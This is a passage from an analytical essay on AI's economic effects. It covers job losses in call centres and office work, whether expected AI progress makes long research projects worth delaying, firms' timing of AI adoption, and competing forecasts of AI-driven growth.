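American figures show a similar decline. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, cites official counts of 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and 2,753,000 in 2026, a fall of 3.7 percent. It also reports that 30 to 45 percent of call-centre staff leave every year. An employer that loses 30 percent of its staff a year can shrink by 5 percent by not hiring for two months. AI could therefore remove many of these jobs before any employer announces layoffs.

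Most former call-centre workers have not moved into better jobs. Revelio Labs finds that about 11 percent of those in middle-income countries who changed jobs went into technical support, software and similar work, where typical pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The Philippines is the main counterexample. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports that the country's contact centres and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a 3.7 percent increase, and employed 1.68 million. These numbers come from the industry's association and include back-office work as well as phone calls. They also end before the steepest part of the worldwide decline.

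Both sets of figures can be right. If companies move calls from Ohio to Manila while AI reduces the total number that people answer, call-centre employment can rise in the Philippines even as it falls worldwide. AI may also make such moves easier. Fortune (2026) reports that automatic translation on eBay raised exports by 17.5 percent, and the economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI may now be making labour easier to trade across languages in the same way.

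The Philippine industry might have grown faster without AI, so its growth does not prove that AI has replaced nobody there. Its leaders once hoped to employ 2.5 million people by 2028 and now hope for 2.14 million at most. Punongbayan thinks the old target was simply too ambitious, since it required growth of almost 10 percent a year. American proposals to discourage firms from using foreign call centres might also make clients hold off, so a future slowdown would not be clear evidence of AI's effect either.

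The industry that looked most exposed to AI has lost about 5% of its jobs in two and a half years. That is too slow to call replacement, but it could become replacement if the decline keeps accelerating.

### Missing white-collar jobs

The losses in office work are larger, but their cause is less clear. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5 percent) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

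Most of the missing workers were never hired in the first place. The report says AI may be responsible but also mentions high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) had noted that output in finance, information and professional services was still growing while employment in them fell. Automation would produce this pattern, but so would a temporary hiring pause at companies that had hired too many people.

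The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline. White-collar employment was already below its April level in September 2023, when fewer than 4 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. AI could still explain a growing part of the shortfall since 2025, as agents improved and more firms used AI.

Young workers are the best group in which to look for displacement, because AI can most easily do their routine tasks. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy barely changed. Punongbayan also cites a Stanford study of American payrolls, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen behind that of their peers in other jobs, mainly because of weaker hiring.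 Both results are consistent with AI reducing the hiring of young workers, but the average for job advertisements includes the boom of 2021 and 2022, which may make recent hiring look unusually low. The Stanford researchers call their findings descriptive and do not say that AI was the cause.

Carollo and colleagues see some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations, and think most of the change is still to come. A Brookings review, however, finds the evidence inconclusive and says it is too soon to conclude that AI has harmed any particular group. In June, Yale's Budget Lab likewise found no clear link between AI use and changes in American employment.

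Almost all businesses report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. In a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, cited by Tabarrok, 2.3 percent of businesses said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0 percent said AI had reduced it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. The answers were almost identical two years earlier.

The survey is useful evidence against mass layoffs, but it could miss slower displacement. A manager who leaves a vacancy open may not attribute that to AI. A translation agency that loses its customers to a chatbot might blame weak demand, and agencies that have already closed can't respond. The survey also counts a company with 50,000 employees the same as a corner shop, although Tabarrok reports that firms of different sizes gave similar answers.

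### Will the effects stay small?

The small effects seen in 2026 could stay limited if AI only helps with a narrow set of tasks, as Acemoglu expects, or they could be the start of a steep rise. The Richmond Fed contrasts Acemoglu's view with that of Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for massive productivity gains. Acemoglu published his argument in 2024 and based it on the tasks models could do then, so it is little help in predicting the effects of agents that can finish a day's work.

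The two futures would look alike at first. Suppose AI has raised total output by 0.5 percent so far, close to the rough calculation above.

| | If AI adds 0.2 points every year | If the effect doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| After 1 year | 0.7% | 1% |
| After 3 years | 1.1% | 4% |
| After 5 years | 1.5% | 16% |

After one year the difference is 0.3 percentage points, smaller than the usual swings in productivity growth. After three years it is almost 3 points and would be easy to see. If firms are also in the early dip of a productivity J-curve, the difference might take longer to show.

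Wider adoption alone would not produce the steep curve. The share of American firms using AI grew by about 40 percent in the eleven months to October 2026, and Allen reports that the share of workers using it daily grew by 32 percent in the year to November 2025. If daily use keeps growing at that rate, the total effect will double each year only if the gain per daily user also grows by about half each year. That is implausible if people use chatbots to help write emails, but more plausible if they start handing whole projects to agents.

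Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predict that over the next three years AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that large companies expect to cut staff because of AI, while small ones expect to add a few. They also found that routine clerical jobs are already declining and that demand for skilled technical workers is rising.

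A productivity gain of 1.4 percent over three years would be a clear change from the present but far from explosive growth. Firms have been good at predicting whether they will adopt AI within six months, but predicting what it will do for them in three years is much harder, especially since most have barely used it.

Repeating the same survey in 2028 or 2029 would be one of the simplest tests. If nine in ten executives still reported no effect, the steep curve would be in serious doubt. Soto and colleagues recommend watching the gap in productivity growth between sectors that are more and less exposed to AI. Productivity was already growing faster in the more exposed sectors, so the gap would have to become much wider than it was before 2023 to be an important sign.

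The cause of weak hiring among young office workers will be clearer once interest rates have fallen. If high rates were the main cause, hiring should recover. If it recovers everywhere except in the occupations most exposed to AI, the interest-rate explanation will look much weaker. For call centres, researchers need to know how many customer problems AI resolves without a person, as well as how many people work there. It would be strong evidence that AI was replacing workers if call-centre employment in the Philippines fell while American clients were still free to send work abroad and customers were still getting as much help.

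Statistics on new companies may give the earliest warning, because start-ups built around AI could take customers from established firms that barely use it. Statistical agencies could compare sales per employee at firms founded since 2025 and at older firms in the same industry, and track how quickly the new firms gain market share.

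## Whether expected AI makes other research not worth starting

Adoption figures show what AI has displaced so far, but a team deciding whether to begin a 15-year research project has to guess what AI will be able to do before the project ends. If AI would reach the same result after ten years anyway, the team's work might add very little. Two older calculations deal with the same problem for computers and starships, where the arithmetic is simpler.

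### The computer worth waiting for

For decades, the computing power available at a given price doubled about every 18 months, a trend called Moore's law. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), showed that researchers with a fixed budget can sometimes finish a long calculation sooner by starting it later, on a better computer.

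Suppose a calculation would take N months on a computer bought today. If the researchers wait s months before buying one, the number of months until they finish is:

s + N × 2^(−s/18)

The first term is the wait, and the second is the running time on the faster machine. Waiting one month adds a month to the first term but makes the computer about 3.85 percent faster (ln 2 divided by 18, where ln 2 is about 0.693), which shortens an N-month run by about 0.0385 × N months. The added wait equals the time saved when N is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Researchers should start any shorter calculation at once and delay a longer one until its running time has fallen to 26 months.

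| Running time on today's computer | Best wait | Running time after the wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | none | 20 months | 20 months |
| 41 months | 12 months | 26 months | 38 months |
| 60 months | 22 months | 26 months | 48 months |
| 120 months | 40 months | 26 months | 66 months |

Gottbrath and colleagues say they wrote their paper in two days, and they recommend spending the wait for faster computers at the beach. *Simulations* (2012) gives the same rule more seriously and warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation, which will fail at some point. If it failed during the wait, the researchers would have lost that time for nothing.

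### Starships that overtake each other

In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) applied similar reasoning to a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, a ship travelling at 150 kilometres a second would take about 12,000 years, so a later and faster ship would almost certainly overtake it. Travellers who always expect a faster ship may therefore never leave, a problem Kennedy calls the incentive trap.

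But the waiting should end at some point. According to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), if speeds double every century, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, when the journey would take 145 years and the travellers would arrive 780 years from now. If they waited 690 years, the journey would take only 100 years, but they would arrive ten years later. The 145 years come from the same formula as the 26 months, the doubling time divided by ln 2, since 100/ln 2 is about 144.

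The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller 2017) found that top speeds doubled about every 15 years from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 space probe. At that rate, leaving immediately would be best for any journey that would already take less than about 22 years, and the best time to begin the 12,000-year voyage would be in about 137 years instead of 635. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue.

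### Research teams can change their tools

The formula seems to favour waiting when applied to research. Postponing a 15-year project would bring an earlier result if AI doubled the speed of such work at least every ten years or so (15 × ln 2 is 10.4). Many people who expect transformative AI soon predict much faster gains.

But the formula assumes that whoever starts early must keep the old equipment. A starship cannot change its engine halfway to Barnard's Star, but a research team can usually adopt better software partway through a project. The table shows how much upgrading matters if the speed of the work doubles every five years.

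| Plan for a project that takes 15 years with today's tools | Years until the result |
|---|---|
| Start now and never change tools | 15 |
| Wait 5.3 years, then keep the tools of that time | 12.5 |
| Start now and adopt better tools as they arrive | 8.1 |

A team that can keep upgrading its tools never gets its result sooner by waiting, but it may save labour. *You should delay engineering heavy research*, a January 2025 post by an AI safety researcher, suggests assuming that the time needed for coding halves every year. A two-year coding project would then take six months if it began two years later. It would finish half a year later than if it had started immediately, but the researcher could use three quarters of the labour for something else.

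The researcher judged that half of the papers in a review of the previous year's work were published at the wrong time. One documented attacks on AI models that were soon out of date, and the same work would have been easier and more relevant in 2026. Another showed how outsiders could steal part of a commercial model, and publishing it immediately was right because a warning is most useful before somebody exploits the weakness.

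This advice suits people who have more ideas than time. Someone who postpones the only promising programme in a field saves much less if they have nothing else useful to do meanwhile.

AI could also make long projects less attractive even when nobody expects it to finish them first. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) models a researcher who finds ideas and then chooses how far to develop each one. When AI speeds up the search for ideas, the researcher abandons more projects and develops the rest less thoroughly, because each extra month spent on an old idea now means giving up more new ones. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a 15-year programme may have trouble keeping its staff.

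### How many years of use to expect

Whether a project is worth starting depends less on who finishes first than on how long people will use the result. An invented example covers the next 60 years. A project is ready in year 15, so without AI people would use its result for 45 years. AI able to overtake it arrives in year 10 (a 40 percent chance), year 25 (30 percent) or year 60 (30 percent). The expected years of use are:

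0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 45 = 16.5

If the AI's better answer takes another 15 years to spread, people keep using the project's result in the meantime, and the expected figure rises to 25 years. The table also includes a shorter and a longer project with the same chances.

| Project is ready in | Years of use without AI | Expected years if AI overtakes it at once | Expected years if AI's answer takes 15 years to spread |
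|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 55 | 24.5 | 35 |
| Year 15 | 45 | 16.5 | 25 |
| Year 30 | 30 | 9 | 12 |

The recovery to 25 years is probably overstated, because doctors or factories that are slow to adopt AI's answer will probably be slow to adopt the project's result too. A result that is ready in year 15 but also takes 15 years to spread belongs in the last row, with 12 expected years of use. Slow adoption therefore helps technologies already in use much more than those still in the laboratory.

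If each year of use is worth the same, a fall from 45 years of use to 16.5 still leaves the project worth starting as long as its benefits without AI would have been at least 2.7 times its cost. The threshold falls to about 2.4 if the costs are spread evenly and the team can stop when AI arrives in year 10.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80 percent of its expected value. This more encouraging figure counts only the chance that AI arrives before the book has an effect. The same method would give 60 percent for the example above, where the project keeps only 37 percent of its years of use because AI arriving in year 25 also removes most of them. The simpler method suits the work Ord has in mind, which is meant to help the arrival of AI go well and mainly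 has to be ready in time.

Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time once they account for AI. The best option is often several times better than the next one, so it can lose much of its value and still be the best.

### The case of genetic enhancement

Reprogenetics, which means choosing or changing the genes of future children, is an extreme case because those children take a generation to grow up. Some supporters hope it will produce people intelligent enough to prevent advanced AI from destroying humanity. Critics object that AI will come first. Supporters accept that reprogenetics would be almost useless for this purpose if such AI arrived within 15 years, because children born today would still be at school.

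Supporters of human enhancement research mainly reply that nobody can be confident AI will arrive before the research pays off. Suppose dangerous AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already. The chance that it has still not arrived is 12.9 percent after 40 years and 7.7 percent after 50. If enhanced people could make the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50, they would be in time for the 5.2 percent of cases in which AI arrives between those dates.

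| Chance of arrival each year | Time until arrival is as likely as not | Chance that AI arrives between years 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 53 years | 7.3% |
| 5% | 14 years | 5.2% |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.0% |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01% |

The first row roughly matches *Views on when AGI comes*, in which a leading supporter of this argument gave a median date of about 2075 and admitted having almost no idea when AGI would arrive. The argument is still plausible at 10 percent a year but fails at 20, so it depends on dates more than its supporters suggest when they emphasize uncertainty.

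It also assumes that AI would otherwise be catastrophic and that the enhanced generation would prevent the catastrophe. If each assumption had a 20 percent chance of being true, the 5.2 percentage points would shrink to about 0.2. That might still justify some funding, since very few people work on the problem and human survival is at stake, but it would not justify much confidence.

Critics suggest enhancing the intelligence of adults instead of children, which would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Supporters answer that nobody knows how to make adults much more intelligent, and that each experiment could take months or years. Geneticists, by contrast, can already learn from the genes of people alive today. Enhancing adults may therefore take just as long, even though it seems faster.

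The same methods could also lower children's risk of disease. Parents would value that long before any child was old enough to work on AI, and it would remain useful until medicine could treat the diseases as effectively as genetics could prevent them. The programme could therefore be worthwhile even if transformative AI arrived before the children grew up.

### Research that gains value when AI arrives

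Some research complements AI, because AI can do more with the results than people can. The startup Periodic Labs is building automated laboratories on this premise, to produce data that exist nowhere else, including results from failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company calls intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient" for science. The company has a financial interest in this claim, but the history of AlphaFold supports it. AlphaFold would have come later if the laboratories that supplied its data had stopped work in 1990 to wait for better computers.

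The strongest example of research still worth starting is work that needs data collected over a long time. If a study that follows people for 15 years as they age starts in 2027, it will have its data in 2042. If researchers wait for powerful AI and it arrives in 2037, they won't have the same data until 2052. AI could plan the study better and analyse the data in an afternoon, but it could not make the participants age faster, so expecting AI soon is a reason to start such a study earlier.

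Unfinished ideas are a weaker example. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post on AI safety, argues that people should keep working on theories they have no hope of completing, because AI systems could take over the work and would need to know which directions looked promising. One reader replied that short timelines probably reduce the value of such research tenfold, since researchers could spend the time on work that would be useful sooner, and that a mistaken theory might mislead the AI. The tenfold figure is a guess, but the objection is fair. A capable AI system might work out a half-finished theory in a day, but it could not reconstruct measurements that nobody took.

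Waiting also does harm that no single researcher sees. A reader of Centauri Dreams described a calculation that took a year on a $100,000 computer in 1982 and would later have taken less than two hours on a $400 one. Waiting would have been sensible for that person, but if every customer had waited, manufacturers would have had no sales to pay for developing the better machine. Likewise, if a whole field stops because AI will probably solve its problems, its experts retire and nobody trains replacements. In the 60-year example, AI has a 30 percent chance of taking the full 60 years, and society would then have gone without the result for 45 of those years.

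Public funders have more reason than individual scientists to support long projects that AI might overtake. A funder can back a hundred projects and accept that AI will overtake forty of them, while a scientist has only one career and may lose most of the credit for a decade's work if AI overtakes it.

### How faster AI progress can delay adoption

The expected years of use also depend on when people adopt what AI offers, and rapid progress may make them wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) explains this with a real-options model, in which being able to decide later has value.

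A firm can deploy AI fully now, at a large cost that it cannot recover, or it can run a pilot or wait. A pilot costs less and earns nothing at first, but it lets the firm learn how to use AI. After a pilot or a wait, the firm sees how good AI has become and deploys it only if that will be profitable. A firm that deploys at once starts earning sooner, but it may capture only part of later improvements because it has built its system around today's models.

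Better expected AI raises the value of all three choices, but by different amounts. It favours waiting over deploying now when:

k × P > ρ × (k + d)

Here k is the firm's present skill at using AI, and P is the chance that deploying later will pay off. ρ is the share of later improvement that a system installed today would capture, and d is the extra skill the firm would gain by deploying now. Tewari's illustrative values are 0.8 for k and 0.2 for d. If P is 90 percent, the left side is 0.72 and the right side equals ρ, so faster progress favours waiting if today's system would capture less than 72 percent of later improvement.

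For a pilot, the left side also includes the skill gained from the pilot. Tewari sets this at 0.4, which raises the left side to 1.08 if P is still 90 percent. Since ρ cannot exceed one, faster progress then always favours a pilot over immediate deployment.

The next table applies Tewari's formulas to a system that captures half of later improvement. The values are in arbitrary units.

| Expected quality of later AI (today = 1) | Deploy now | Run a pilot | Wait |
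|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | **0.130** | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.415 | **0.726** | 0.160 |

When the firm expects better AI, every choice is worth more, but the best choice changes from deploying now to running a pilot. This change depends on how easily the firm can upgrade. If its system could capture 90 percent of later improvement, deploying now would be best in both rows. A company that sends text to a chatbot can often switch models in a day, whereas a hospital may have to retest its whole system.

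The model leaves out competitors, who could take a cautious firm's customers while it waited. Tewari notes that this competition would make firms deploy earlier. The model also has only two dates, so it cannot show whether a firm would keep postponing. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real firms, and Tewari works for a company that invests in AI.

Some indirect evidence suggests that investors see AI as this kind of option. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied firms whose employees do more of the work that generative AI might change, in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*. After the release of ChatGPT, these firms' share values rose, but the extra interest that bond investors demanded also rose by nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure to AI. Tewari also cites a finding by Gandhi and colleagues that more exposed firms cut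 investment. This is consistent with waiting, but interest rates were rising quickly at the time and may have affected exposed firms differently.

A research team can also work in stages. It could spend the first three years of a 15-year programme collecting data that would be useful whether people or AI finished the work, then decide whether to fund the rest. That would limit the loss if AI came early, while keeping researchers in the field in case it came late.

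## What forecasters and economic models expect, and why they disagree

To estimate how long a research result will stay useful, a funder needs some idea of when powerful AI will arrive and how much it will change. Published estimates vary widely. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 from March 2023 to September 2025. In the lowest, by Daron Acemoglu, AI adds 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In the highest, from an Epoch AI model, it adds about 30 points a year to economic growth.

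AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the difference between the highest and lowest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Almost all of that difference comes from the highest forecast. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that the model can produce 30 percent growth with "some reasonable parameter values", but he personally expects such growth to take longer.

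### One formula behind many forecasts

Several of the lower forecasts use the same short formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can help with × share of those where using it pays × labour cost saved × labour's share of all costs

Acemoglu's 2024 paper assumes that AI can help with 20 percent of the tasks in the American economy, and that within ten years it will be profitable on 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. On each of them, AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 27 percent gives 1.24 percent, but the paper estimates a productivity gain of at most 0.71 percent over the decade, because firms also pay for buildings and machines, so their total costs fall by a smaller percentage than their labour costs. The published estimate is consistent with labour making up about 57 percent of costs. Acemoglu then lowers it to 0.53 percent, because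 some tasks will be harder for AI to learn than the ones in early studies.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel read the same research differently. With their inputs, the formula gives a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. A gap that large does not require a radically different view of AI. The second row below illustrates this by slightly more than doubling each of Acemoglu's first three inputs, though Aghion and Bunel's own values may differ.

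| | Tasks AI can help with | Share where using it pays | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Each input slightly more than doubled | 43% | 49% | 57% | 6.8% |

None of these inputs is easy to measure. The 23 percent figure comes from a study of computer vision, so it may not apply to language models, and the share of tasks where AI is cost-effective rises as AI gets cheaper.

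The choice of period matters too. Economists at the International Monetary Fund used almost the same first three inputs for Europe and got a gain of about 1 percent. They spread it over five years, which gives 0.2 points a year, nearly three times Acemoglu's annual figure.

In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek used an even simpler version. They assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work was about 60 percent of the economy, which gives a productivity gain of 18 percent over ten years. That is 25 times Acemoglu's result, mainly because they assumed that AI helps with all cognitive work.

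Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with past technologies instead of counting tasks. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched that of computers in the United States around 2000. Both figures assume that the gains start in 2024, without a delay like the roughly 30 years that electricity took to raise productivity.

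Acemoglu still sees little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he pointed out that employment in customer service and manufacturing had barely changed in recent years. But he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*, that AI is likely to displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 4.6 percent of tasks, because it counts jobs that disappear rather than tasks that AI helps with.

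The formula counts only savings on work that people already do. It leaves out new products and discoveries, so a low result isn't evidence that AI will fail to overtake other research.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds a larger model around the same formula. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits if people think AI will be important, although a forecast of mass unemployment doesn't obviously help it sell AI.

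In the model, AI can affect the tasks of cognitive workers, such as managers, engineers and office staff, who make up 62 percent of employment. It cannot affect the tasks of other workers, such as electricians and cleaners. Each scenario sets how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it helps, how often it works alone and how many new tasks it creates for people.

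| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
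| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the modest scenario, AI does or helps with 4 percent of tasks and raises productivity by 0.7 percent. This is close to Acemoglu's estimate, but it happens by 2030 instead of over ten years. In the extreme scenario, each of the first three assumptions is 2.5 to 3 times as large as in the modest one (with the gain measured in logarithms, as in the model), and together they make the formula's result 20 times as large.

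GDP rises by more than productivity because automated work needs machines. In the substantial scenario, productivity is about 3 percent higher than without AI. Most of the remaining rise in GDP comes from a 14 percent increase in buildings and equipment, including computers.

Unemployment rises because cognitive workers who lose their jobs need time to find other kinds of work. In the extreme scenario, nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Workers as a whole get 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger, which is almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital.

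These results depend on how fast companies can build machines and data centres. If capital is hard to expand, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher than without AI and average wages are 9 percent lower. If companies can get any amount of capital without paying more for it, GDP is 43 percent higher and average wages 30 percent higher.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the middle one is not their best guess. They also leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. This omission greatly affects the wage results. In the extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive work is 34 percent higher than without AI because those workers become scarce, but robots that could wire a house or clean a hospital would remove that advantage.

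### Why research adds so little in the model

New ideas from AI contribute almost nothing by 2030, which is the most important result for the question of obsolescence. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI.

This follows because research in the model gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI increases research only by making the economy larger. If GDP is 5 percent higher, so is the research budget, and ideas accumulate at most 5 percent faster, for example at 1.05 percent a year instead of 1 percent. In the extreme scenario, the economy does about a third more research by 2030. If that continued, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger, but that would take decades.

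MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, expect AI research effort to grow 25-fold every year, which is the main reason the two results differ. In the Anthropic model, new ideas also don't improve AI itself or automate more tasks, so any benefit from AI that improves AI has to come from the assumptions in the table.

Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web version of the model, reports that more than one outside economist who read a draft thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technology. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. The model is useful for studying what happens when AI takes over office work, but it cannot test the claim that AI will overtake other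 inventions.

### What Americans expect

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do as well as a skilled professional. Of those surveyed, 52 percent expect that by 2030 it will run a small online business with no employees, and 39 percent expect it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then. Another 40 percent say it will never make one.

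The median respondent expects people to use AI for about 40 percent of the work it can do and AI to cut the time a suitable task takes by a third. About 30 percent of respondents think it will save no time on such tasks.

Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model. The median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6 percent. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed for this, and they may have had firmer opinions about AI than the rest. Respondents also did not forecast GDP themselves. The model derived a forecast from their views about AI, and people asked directly about growth give lower numbers.

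### What five groups forecast for growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, run between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

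The participants first judged how far AI would advance by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
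- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish research in months or days that now takes years, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The slow scenario's target for software already looks unambitious after the progress of 2026.

The participants then forecast American GDP growth, both overall and if the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives the median forecasts in percent per year, with the two groups of AI experts combined.

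| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Growth of 2.5 percent is slightly above most official forecasts, which are around 2 percent. Even assuming rapid AI progress, no group's median forecast is close to explosive growth. Under the same assumption, economists expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of households to rise from 71 percent to 80 percent. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

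The 2025–2029 figures are low partly because they average over years when the AI in the rapid scenario mostly does not exist yet. But this cannot be the main reason, because economists expect only 3.5 percent two decades later.

In the three Anthropic scenarios, growth from 2025 to 2029 averages about 2.3, 3.6 and 7.9 percent a year, calculated from the published results. Economists therefore expect less growth from rapid AI than the substantial scenario produces, even though AI can affect only 30 percent of tasks in that scenario and the economists' rapid scenario includes capable robots.

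Slow adoption does not fully explain this. If AI advances rapidly, economists expect workers to use generative AI for 24 percent of their hours in 2030. In the substantial scenario, AI does or helps with only 12 percent of tasks. Hours and tasks are different measures, but the comparison suggests that economists expect a smaller gain from each use of AI than in that scenario, or expect other problems to offset the gain.

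The public's answers show a similar gap. When asked directly about growth, people expect 2.4 percent a year. Putting the public's views about AI into the Anthropic model gives about 3.7 percent for the same years. This is weak evidence because the two surveys asked different people at different times. Still, either the model exaggerates the effect of AI or many people do not account for their expectations about AI in their economic forecasts.

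Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, and the sample included just two of the well-known economists whom Karger and colleagues hoped to recruit. The survey website also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn answers towards those rates.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, someone who forecasts 1 percent and someone who forecasts 30 percent would largely agree if they expected the same AI.

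Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They measured how widely economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 were spread and divided the spread by its source:

- 84 percent comes from each economist's own uncertainty.
- 16 percent comes from disagreement about growth within a given scenario.
- 0.3 percent comes from disagreement about which scenario will happen.

The last figure is tiny because economists expect rapid AI to add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them give the rapid scenario a chance of less than 7 percent, and another quarter give it more than 20 percent. Two economists who differ by that much but agree about everything else would have growth forecasts little more than 0.1 percentage points apart. Economists disagree more about how fast the economy would grow in each scenario. The middle half of their forecasts runs from 2.9 to 4.5 percent for rapid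 AI and from 1.5 to 2.2 percent for slow AI.

The result therefore describes people who already expect a modest effect. The date of full automation matters a great deal to someone who thinks it would raise growth to 30 percent. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one participant may have imagined AI slightly better than in the moderate scenario while another imagined an intelligence explosion. The calculation would then count their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because the participants' written reasons suggest that they pictured similar kinds of AI.

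Cunningham's explanation fits the published models better. Acemoglu assumes that firms will use AI profitably on 4.6 percent of tasks within a decade, whereas in Epoch AI's model, AI automates most tasks within two decades. Karger and colleagues' explanation fits the economists they surveyed, and three other pieces of evidence support it.

AI experts forecast growth of 5.3 percent for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, while economists who had read the same description forecast 3.5 percent. Participants in a separate panel in February 2026 considered rapid progress more likely, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. The forecasts should have risen if expectations about AI were driving them.

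The third is Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, an older debate between Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy. Both assumed that AI had automated the vast majority of tasks. Besiroglu then put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent, so they disagreed about AI's effects rather than its capabilities.

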